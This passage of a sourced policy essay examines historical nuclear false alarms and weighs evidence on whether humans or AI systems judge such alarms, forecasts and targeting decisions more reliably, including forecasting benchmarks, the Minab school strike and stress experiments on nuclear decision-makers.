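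Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping the land-based missiles, relies on their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. GAO, however, thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Huessy and Sagan could both be right, since a fault that does little harm in calm conditions might do much more during a crisis.

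### Petrov's satellites and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, sunlight caused a Soviet warning computer to falsely report one missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. They think high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep background sunlight out, but near the autumn equinox that angle let far more in.

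According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov had two reasons for doubt besides the small number of missiles. He distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radars would not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. Petrov believed that the authorities had rushed the satellites into service and that investigators later tried to make him the scapegoat.

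NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits Petrov with possibly preventing an all-out nuclear war. Whether he did depends on how his superiors would have responded if he had confirmed the alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and it is unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time. Soviet forces seem to have been organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, and higher command centres would have assessed the alarm for themselves. Petrov was right that the alarm was false, and it took courage to say so, but he was probably not the last safeguard.

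On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large research rocket off the coast of Norway, and its track resembled the opening of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The radars had worked properly. By most accounts the error was human, because Norway had announced the launch in advance but the notice never reached the radar crews. Of the five alarms, this is the only one known to have reached a head of state, and the evidence for how seriously Yeltsin took it is largely his own word.

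### What upper limit the record supports

None of these alarms led to a launch. The rule of three, or its exact version when there are only a few cases, turns this into an upper limit on the chance that a false alarm leads to a mistaken launch. The limit depends on which alarms count as serious:

| Alarms counted | Number | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | none |
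| Threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
| The same, plus the three known from early 1978 | 7 | 35% |
| Display conferences over possible threats | 147 | 2% |
| All display conferences | 3,850 | 0.08% |

The larger counts give a false sense of precision, because most of the alarms were easy to dismiss. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that the Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year and that duty officers quickly dismissed them, generally because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction. If only four of the 147 possible threats could have led to a launch, the other 143 are not evidence of safety, and the limit goes back up to 53 per cent. Even the small counts may be too high. One chip caused all three alarms in May and June 1980, so they were not independent tests, and by 6 June everyone knew that the system was producing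 false data.

These limits also apply to the whole chain of people, sensors and procedures. No American alarm in the table reached a missile attack conference, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a president would decide wrongly. Because no attack occurred, they also cannot be used to estimate how often the chain would miss one.

Smaller errors are more informative because some of them happened. If the four threat assessment conferences all started as possible-threat display conferences, officers raised 4 out of 147 harmless alarms to the next level, or 2.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 7 per cent). This is about the closest the public record comes to a measured human false-alarm rate for nuclear warning, and it could serve as a benchmark for an AI system. But the four may not all have been errors. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile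 Warning* (1980) describes the decision to convene the March 1980 conference, over the Kurile Islands launches, as prudent.

Finally, all four false alarms came in peacetime. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* warns that a similar failure may eventually happen when leaders are ready to believe it. An error rate measured in 1979 might be far below the rate in a crisis like the worst week of October 1962.

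### Who is left to count, and what they can see

If a mistaken launch had grown into a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. If each serious alarm had a 10 per cent chance of ending that way, about 48 out of 100 worlds would survive seven alarms, and historians in all 48 would find no such war in their records. At 1 per cent, about 93 worlds would survive, and their historians would find the same thing.

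Philosophers disagree about whether the lack of disasters is evidence of safety. On one view it is not, because survivors would see no disasters however dangerous the world had been. On another, survival favours the safer hypothesis because it was more likely under that hypothesis (93 versus 48). The upper limits in the table assume the second view. The problem is smaller for a limited mistaken launch, because many people would have survived to record it.

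Near misses largely avoid this problem because people survive them, but governments keep many of them secret. The public did not learn about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. More records of false alerts and conference calls appeared only with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In a June 1980 memo, Brown told Carter that the Pentagon had to fix its computers with "a minimum of publicity". Before that month, NORAD had kept no records of false messages from faulty computers, though its staff thought they happened two or three times a year. False warnings from the Cuban Missile Crisis also stayed almost unknown for many years, and those cases would be the most useful for studying how people perform under pressure.

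GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false events had continued after 1980, although NORAD had addressed the faults. Much less information is public about Soviet and Russian false alarms.

Secrecy can bias different estimates in opposite directions. A government could hardly hide a mistaken nuclear launch, so the missing alarms must all have ended without one, and including them would lower the upper limit on the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. Lesser failures are easier to hide, so estimates of how often they happen may be too low. For example, if an officer firmly believed a false alarm and a colleague talked him out of it, both might prefer that nobody wrote it down.

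Publicity creates another bias. Petrov is famous because he overruled a computer that had made a dramatic mistake. Few people have heard of the duty officer who declined to widen the call in October 1979. Software that discards a false signal before anyone sees it gets no attention, although warning computers may do this far more often than people correct them. Famous near misses are therefore mostly cases in which machines failed and people did well, so counting them does not show which is more reliable.

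### What an AI would have done

Michael O'Hanlon argues against trusting AI with nuclear decisions in Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, using the Cuban Missile Crisis, Petrov's alarm and the NATO exercise of late 1983 as examples. He thinks an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day, and perhaps on many imaginary scenarios, might have started a nuclear war in all three cases. He concedes that a very good system might have recognized the need for restraint, perhaps better than some people would. He is writing about AI that makes the decision, but an AI adviser with the same training could also push a president toward war.

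Petrov's alarm is a weaker example than it looks. The received wisdom was that an American attack would be massive, so a program trained on simulated all-out attacks might also have flagged five missiles as unusual. O'Hanlon thinks that an AI system, or a different officer, would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion, for example that the missiles were meant to kill the Soviet leadership. He also assumes that doctrine called for immediate retaliation, which is doubtful if Soviet forces were organised to wait for explosions. Whether a program would have judged the alarm correctly depends on details nobody can now establish: which scenarios its developers would have chosen, where they would have set the threshold and whether the program would have had to wait for radar.

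The Cuban missile crisis supports O'Hanlon better. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions, and a program trained to agree with experts would presumably have recommended them too. But its advice would then have been about as bad as the advisers', which is the relevant comparison for decision support. Kennedy rejected their advice and could have rejected the program's as well.

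Supporters of AI can argue that software would have spotted some of these faults sooner, which is plausible for the American computer failures. Brown's memo shows that the satellites and radars detected no attack in 1979, when NORAD's processed output showed a simulated one. The simulation would have fooled a program that relied on that output, but a program that compared the output with the sensor data could have flagged the conflict immediately, both then and in 1980.

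That comparison does not need AI. After June 1980 the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. AI would also have saved little time, because officers noticed the anomalies within a minute in 1979 and, according to Brown, within two to three minutes in June 1980. Procedures took up most of the half hour on 3 June, and a faster diagnosis would have shortened them only if commanders had agreed in advance to stand down on the software's instruction. Another reason for caution is that software failed to stop the error on 6 June, even though its designers had seen the same fault three days earlier.

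AI might have helped most in 1995, by matching the radar track to Norway's announcement, if someone had given it the announcement. In 1960 and 1983 it would have needed designers who anticipated that the Moon or mirror-like clouds could cause false alarms, or enough general knowledge to identify those causes itself. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently dealt with the clouds by adding a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. This was probably more reliable than a cleverer interpretation of one satellite's data.

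Researchers cannot settle the question by giving these cases to a current language model. Accounts of Petrov's decision are widely available online, so a model that dismissed a warning of five missiles might be repeating his answer rather than working it out. People also ended all five alarms without a launch. An AI system could have been quicker or put fewer bomber crews on alert, but it could not have done better at avoiding a launch.

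## Fields where human and machine errors can be counted

There have been too few serious nuclear alarms to show whether people or machines judge them better, and none came from a real attack. Drivers, pilots, doctors and professional forecasters make far more judgements and usually find out whether they were right. In several of these fields machines now match or beat people, which is the best evidence that supporters of AI advice have. How far that evidence applies to a nuclear crisis depends on which of the four nuclear tasks each field resembles.

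### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. Typically, a clinician and a formula predict an outcome for the same patients, such as relapse, and researchers later check what happened. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 of these comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formula was clearly more accurate in 63, the expert in eight, and the other 65 were roughly tied. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

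Formulas do well largely because they give the same facts the same weight every time, which a tired clinician doesn't. This supports the claim that software could outperform frightened and exhausted officers. But setting those weights requires past cases with known outcomes, and no past nuclear alarm turned out to be an attack. Many of the comparisons also reported overall accuracy without showing how each side's misses compared with its false alarms.

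Psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows he has just broken his leg. Experts tend to overrule formulas too often, which is one reason their predictions are less accurate than the formulas'. But the simulated attack of November 1979 was an exception of this kind, and officers recognized it by comparing their screens with the sensors. Average accuracy in ordinary cases is weak evidence of whether people or machines would be better at spotting the next exception.

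### Cars and fighter jets

Waymo publishes comparisons between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same cities. By June 2026 the cars had covered about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had (about three instead of 58), and 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (about 78 instead of 435). Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the cars' true rate were high enough to produce nine serious crashes over that distance, about the 95 per cent upper confidence limit, it would be 85 per cent below the human rate.

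The comparison works because crashes are common, obvious and quickly reported, and because Waymo counts them regardless of who was at fault. It also depends on Waymo disclosing its driverless mileage. Companies have to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a person was driving, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers. To compare officers with software, a government would similarly have to record every alert they assessed, as well as their mistakes.

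The result covers driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. These places get little snow, and few people there deliberately try to make the cars crash.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes caused about three-quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to pull up, the software rolls the wings level and puts the jet into a climb. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

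These cases are unusually good evidence because investigators can calculate what would have happened without the software. For example, a jet that is diving with an unconscious pilot will hit the ground. The designers kept false alarms low by making the software wait until a conscious pilot would normally have reacted. However, the software takes control instead of giving advice, and an unnecessary climb does little harm, unlike an unnecessary missile launch.

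Sensor classification is the nuclear task most like driving and flying, because missiles obey the laws of physics, and analysts see hundreds of launches a month and soon learn what each one was. Even so, machines are not always more accurate than people. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the American military's AI system for finding targets, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and a missile's exhaust plume is easier to recognise than a camouflaged vehicle. But the drop in bad conditions suggests that good average accuracy might not hold when an enemy is trying to hide.

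### Forecasting what other countries will do

Until 2025 the best human forecasters clearly beat AI at predicting world events. By late 2026 the two were about equal. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one of the most direct comparisons, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

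| Season | AI team's score | Statistically significant win for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. That rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but either team could still be a few points better. The result also depends on which AI programs are included, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every program.

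A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the questions are generated from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflict, a type of question that suits software. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second half.

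Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from that round is becoming less reliable, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. The objection about old human scores doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because people and AI competed at the same time, or to the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI programs came first, second and fifth in the Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won.

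Competing on unanswered questions matters because an AI system may have read the answers to old ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes this leakage as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. Telling a model to answer as if the outcome were unknown is a poor remedy. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, researchers who tried this in one experiment found a 52 per cent gap in accuracy scores. The review casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters, because they relied on questions that had already been answered.

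These tournaments provide what Rhombus's figure of 78 per cent lacks, which is human scores on the same questions. They are good evidence that AI could help with routine predictions about an adversary, such as whether it will test a missile this month. They are weaker evidence about nuclear attack, because the usual scores barely register mistakes about very rare events. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose that an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and that one forecaster says 0.1 per cent while another says 1 per cent. On average, the second forecaster's score is worse by only:

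*(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008*

Forecasting a 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack when the true chance is 0.1 per cent adds only about 0.00008 to the expected Brier score on that question, where lower scores are better. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best AI on ForecastBench by 0.02, about 250 times as much. A forecaster could therefore top the rankings while overstating the chance of attack tenfold, an error that might lead a president to make a very different decision.

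### Warships and missile batteries

When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship was using Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced combat system. According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis correctly recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. They were in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, roughly the time a president would have to deliberate in a nuclear crisis. Software that checked the crew's reports against the recorded track might have prevented the shootdown. A better display might have too, because the ship's large screens didn't show altitude and the crew had to read it from changing numbers on a smaller one.

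Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shooting down two friendly jets and killing three airmen. In March the software classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar, and in April it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Operators could have prevented both launches. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew in March had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

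The Patriot record also shows that a large share of shots can be mistaken even when the error rate is very low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units might have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, two mistaken shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly jets were two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent. At the same error rate, the share of mistaken targets would be much higher in nuclear warning, where real attacks are far rarer.

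Neither disaster shows whether people or machines are more reliable in general. On the *Vincennes* people misread accurate data, and in Iraq they failed to correct wrong classifications. A test of Aegis alone would have missed the *Vincennes* crew's error because the system tracked the airliner correctly, so a test of nuclear decision support has to include the people who use it.

### The school at Minab

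On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building was once part of a naval base, but satellite images showed walls separating it from the base since about 2015 and a play area by 2017. The building was still on an American target list, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

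The Pentagon used AI heavily in the campaign through the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven also supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance. On the first day, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. None of this shows that AI selected the school.

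Most of the public evidence points to older human mistakes. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In March a former senior defence official cautioned against assuming that AI was responsible, because the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades.

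Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. The argument is plausible, but the AI tools the military already had did not prevent the strike. Reviewers could have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

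Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released their report by mid-October, so outsiders do not know what the investigators meant by over-reliance. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission judged that the United States had acted recklessly by failing to update its intelligence and verify the target, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also gave a different account of the intelligence, saying it had suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

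Most likely, people had mislabelled the building long before the war, and AI helped the military act on its target lists faster than anyone checked them. This matters most for AI that combines intelligence from different sources. In 1962 analysts had photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk* in two places but didn't connect them, and software might have made the connection. At Minab the crucial note existed too, but software can't use a note it can't access. Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that supplying the system with current and accurate data was its biggest challenge.

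Speed can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. If software halves the share of targets that are mistaken but lets commanders strike three times as many targets, the number of mistakes rises by half.

Targeting errors can in principle be counted, because investigators can usually find out afterwards what a building was. A military could then compare how often people and AI nominate the wrong target. But as of early July, commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review of the Minab strike that normally follows a notable strike. An official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Without error counts for targets nominated by people and by AI, Minab shows only that a system with AI and human approval can fail badly.

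### When nobody sees the alternative

A judge who grants bail can find out whether the defendant commits another crime, but one who refuses it never learns what the defendant would have done. If software would have released that defendant, nobody can tell whether that would have been the right decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any comparison in which the decision determines which outcomes people see.

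Suppose leaders face 200 military crises and threaten retaliation in 40 of them, and no attack follows those threats. Software would have advised them to wait in 30 of the 40. The software was wrong in any case where the threat prevented an attack, and right in any case where no attack was coming and the leaders took an unnecessary risk. The record does not show which cases were which, so the software could have made anywhere from 0 to 30 errors. Collecting thousands more crises of the same kind would not narrow that range in percentage terms.

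Researchers in other fields can estimate what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Medical researchers assign treatments at random. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who get similar cases but differ in leniency. The defendants whom lenient judges release give some idea of what would have happened if strict judges had released the defendants they jailed. Investigators of a near-crash in a fighter jet can rely on physics. A government can't assign responses to nuclear crises at random, and it has too few crises to compare presidents the way Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges.

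The problem barely affects sensor classification, because a missile follows the same path whatever the duty officer believes about it. Testers can therefore check the software's answer even when the officer overruled it. The same is true of many facts in an intelligence picture, such as whether a building is a school. An adversary, however, may react to what leaders do, so acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. The problem is worst for recommending a response, because the advice compares how different options would turn out and leaders can try only one.

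Forecasting researchers have begun to study this kind of question. A conditional forecast estimates how likely war is if a president raises the alert level, while a causal forecast estimates how much raising it would change that likelihood. The two can conflict because presidents tend to raise alerts in the worst crises. War might therefore follow high alerts more often than low ones, even if raising the alert level helped to prevent it.

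AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions may not extend to conditional ones. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, though they were working on a proper measurement. Software may eventually have an advantage in causal forecasting because it can consider far more possibilities. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person to forecast one by one. At least one company is trying something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

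The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can then mark forecasts against a correct answer, at least for the game. Nobody can replay October 1962, when most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes and he eventually chose a naval blockade. Historians later learned that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which makes air strikes look even more dangerous. The early advice was probably bad, but nobody can count it as an error the way an insurer counts a crash.

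## Experiments on people making nuclear decisions under stress

Researchers can put many people through an invented crisis and compare their choices, which they can't do with a real one. Such experiments are good at showing what sways people but much worse at showing how often they are wrong, a figure required to compare people with AI.

### Fifteen minutes as president

The best-known example is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built it after interviewing former officials. Borger (2021) describes going through it in the *Guardian* article *'15 minutes to save the world'*.

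The participant is sitting in the Oval Office when a siren sounds, and a military officer leads the way to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. The warning staff have high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos, and they expect 2 million Americans to die. A secret service officer is talking about evacuation, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general points to a countdown clock and warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the clock reaches zero. Borger was given 12 minutes and 44 seconds.

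A silent aide then lays out three options. A "limited" strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million people. A full-scale version would kill 10 to 25 million. The third option, which adds war industries and the Russian leadership, would kill 30 to 45 million. Participants can reject all three, but they have to think of that themselves.

The general's warning is probably exaggerated, since about 100 silo missiles survived even the heaviest attack that Montoya and Kemp simulated. Participants who launched to save the missiles were partly acting on bad advice, though a real general might exaggerate too.

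Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two "controlled observations". The project's public summaries do not describe what differed between the experiment's groups. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that Weiner and Kütt also showed the simulation to members of Congress and more than 30 senior congressional staff in January 2022.

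Press reports say 79 people took part in the controlled experiment and 90 per cent of them chose a counter-strike. Neither figure is well established. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that most people picked an escalatory option and very few chose not to respond, which is consistent with the 90 per cent figure. But Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launch at two-thirds. If 71 of 79 people chose a counter-strike, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 81 to 95 per cent, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the difference between the two figures.

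The two figures may describe different groups of participants, or count different things. Borger's own decision would be hard to classify, because he chose a counter-strike but did not launch on warning. He rejected all three options and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, to go ahead only after warheads had landed, which would confirm that the attack was real.

*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is an archived set of transcripts of what participants did and said, and it could settle the matter. Its release was scheduled for 1 December 2025. The archive's record lists no article based on the transcripts, and no journal seems to have published the results, which the Princeton programme had expected in 2024. Until somebody publishes a count, the safest reading is that a clear majority struck back. If the 79 people were split into two equal groups, the experiment could have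 reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a fall from 90 per cent to 65.

Weiner told Borger that participants wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to end the ordeal. She told Riles that people fell back on familiar language and habits, and protected military assets ahead of human lives. Borger himself froze in the last few minutes.

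Weiner and Kütt have a view about the policy they are studying. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped to design and pay for the simulation. Weiner said in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that she hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of current American policy as well as to study behaviour. The script puts strong pressure on participants to respond to the attack. At one point an aide asked Borger how he could face the country if he didn't. Blair's account of presidential exercises suggests that this pressure is realistic, but a script with one adviser urging patience might have produced quite different choices.

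### What Americans say they would accept

Surveys reach far more people but don't recreate the alarms or time pressure of a crisis. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that could end it. About 56 per cent favoured the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill 2 million, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

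In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults versions of the same story that varied the number of soldiers at risk. They ran the survey in autumn 2024, before the real campaign against Iran. When the story did not mention American deaths, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. When it put 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 per cent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians and 36 per cent chose one that would kill 2 million. The 50 per cent is lower than Sagan and Valentino's figure for half as many soldiers, so the level of support seems to depend heavily on whom researchers ask, and when.

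Respondents first chose between the ground war and one nuclear strike. Later they answered again with both strikes on offer:

| Choice | Group that first saw the 100,000-death strike | Group that first saw the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, first question | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Smaller strike, second question | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Larger strike, second question | 4.0% | 5.1% |
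| Either strike, second question | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Scientific American, reporting on an early version of the study, described this as the decoy effect, in which shops use a bad offer to make another look good. The published results are only weak evidence for that. Adding the larger strike as a decoy barely changed total support in the first group (31.6 to 32.2 per cent). Support rose in the second group when the smaller strike was added, but some of that rise may reflect consistent preferences. Somebody who thinks the ground war is better than killing 2 million people but worse than killing 100,000 should switch to the smaller strike once it becomes available.

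The answers in the bottom row are harder to defend. By the second question, both groups had the same three options, but support for a nuclear strike was about eight points higher among people who had started with the more terrible option. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. The order in which people saw the options doesn't affect which is best, so at least some of them were answering inconsistently.

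Slovic and his co-authors found another inconsistency. Respondents were less willing to use a nuclear weapon to cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than to cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. There may be a reason to place special value on reaching zero, but it is hard to think of one based on the soldiers' interests.

Weiner has tested the simpler change of telling people that they may decline to launch. In her survey experiment, more people chose not to launch when the list included that option than when it offered only different nuclear death tolls. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the lowest toll. She infers that they had wanted to hold back but hadn't thought to ask. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente go further in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, stating that most people choose some form of retaliation when the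 list omits "no launch". They cite the underlying study as an unpublished manuscript, and neither they nor Scientific American give percentages. The size of the effect matters because almost any option added to a list will attract some people.

### What stress, haste and lost sleep do to judgement

None of these experiments measured how much fear worsened people's decisions. The evidence on that comes from psychology laboratories, where volunteers typically give a speech to stern judges or hold a hand in icy water before doing a task. Researchers express the drop in performance in standard deviations so that they can combine results from different tasks.

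Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 sets of results, covering 1,829 people, in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016). Grant Shields and colleagues pooled results on basic mental abilities in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (2016). The standard source on sleep loss is Julian Lim and David Dinges's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010), which covers up to two days without sleep.

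| What suffers | Size of the harm (standard deviations) | Share of unaffected people who do better than the average affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions under stress, overall | 0.17 | 57% |
| Decisions under stress where taking risks is a mistake | 0.26 | 60% |
| Decisions under stress in other situations | 0.01 | 50% |
| Working memory under stress | 0.20 | 58% |
| Switching between ways of thinking under stress | 0.30 | 62% |
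| Attention after sleep loss (lapses) | 0.78 | 78% |
| Accuracy of reasoning after sleep loss | 0.13 | 55% |

With no effect, the last column would read 50 per cent, so most of the effects are small. The one on reasoning after sleep loss is small enough that it could be due to chance. Stress did not always do harm. Starcke and Brand found that it made people take more risks, which hurt them only in tasks where taking risks was a disadvantage. Shields and colleagues found that stress made people slightly better at holding back automatic responses.

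Sleep loss impairs simple attention most, so the argument about tired people is stronger for an officer watching a screen at 4 a.m. than for a president choosing between options. But the reasoning tests may understate how much tiredness impairs decisions. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten trained volunteers play a business game with and without sleep. After 32 to 36 hours awake, the volunteers could still analyse a written argument, but their play collapsed because they stuck to old plans when the situation changed. The sample was very small, but sticking to an old plan would be dangerous in a crisis where new reports contradict earlier ones.

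Even experts make more mistakes when they have less time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' chess games at different speeds in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003). Grandmasters blundered about a third more often in rapid games, which allowed each player well under half an hour, than in games lasting hours. They still blundered on fewer than one move in 100. However, grandmasters have seen thousands of similar positions, and no president has had comparable practice responding to nuclear attacks.

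*Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, bears most directly on false alarms. The researchers showed 36 Dutch police officers videos of suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In half of the trials, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. When it could, they were more inclined to shoot and more often shot suspects who were surrendering. In signal detection terms, fear lowered their threshold for shooting. An officer afraid of missing a nuclear attack might react the same way, but one afraid of starting a war, as Sankaran imagines, might raise the threshold instead, and Petrov had reason to fear both.

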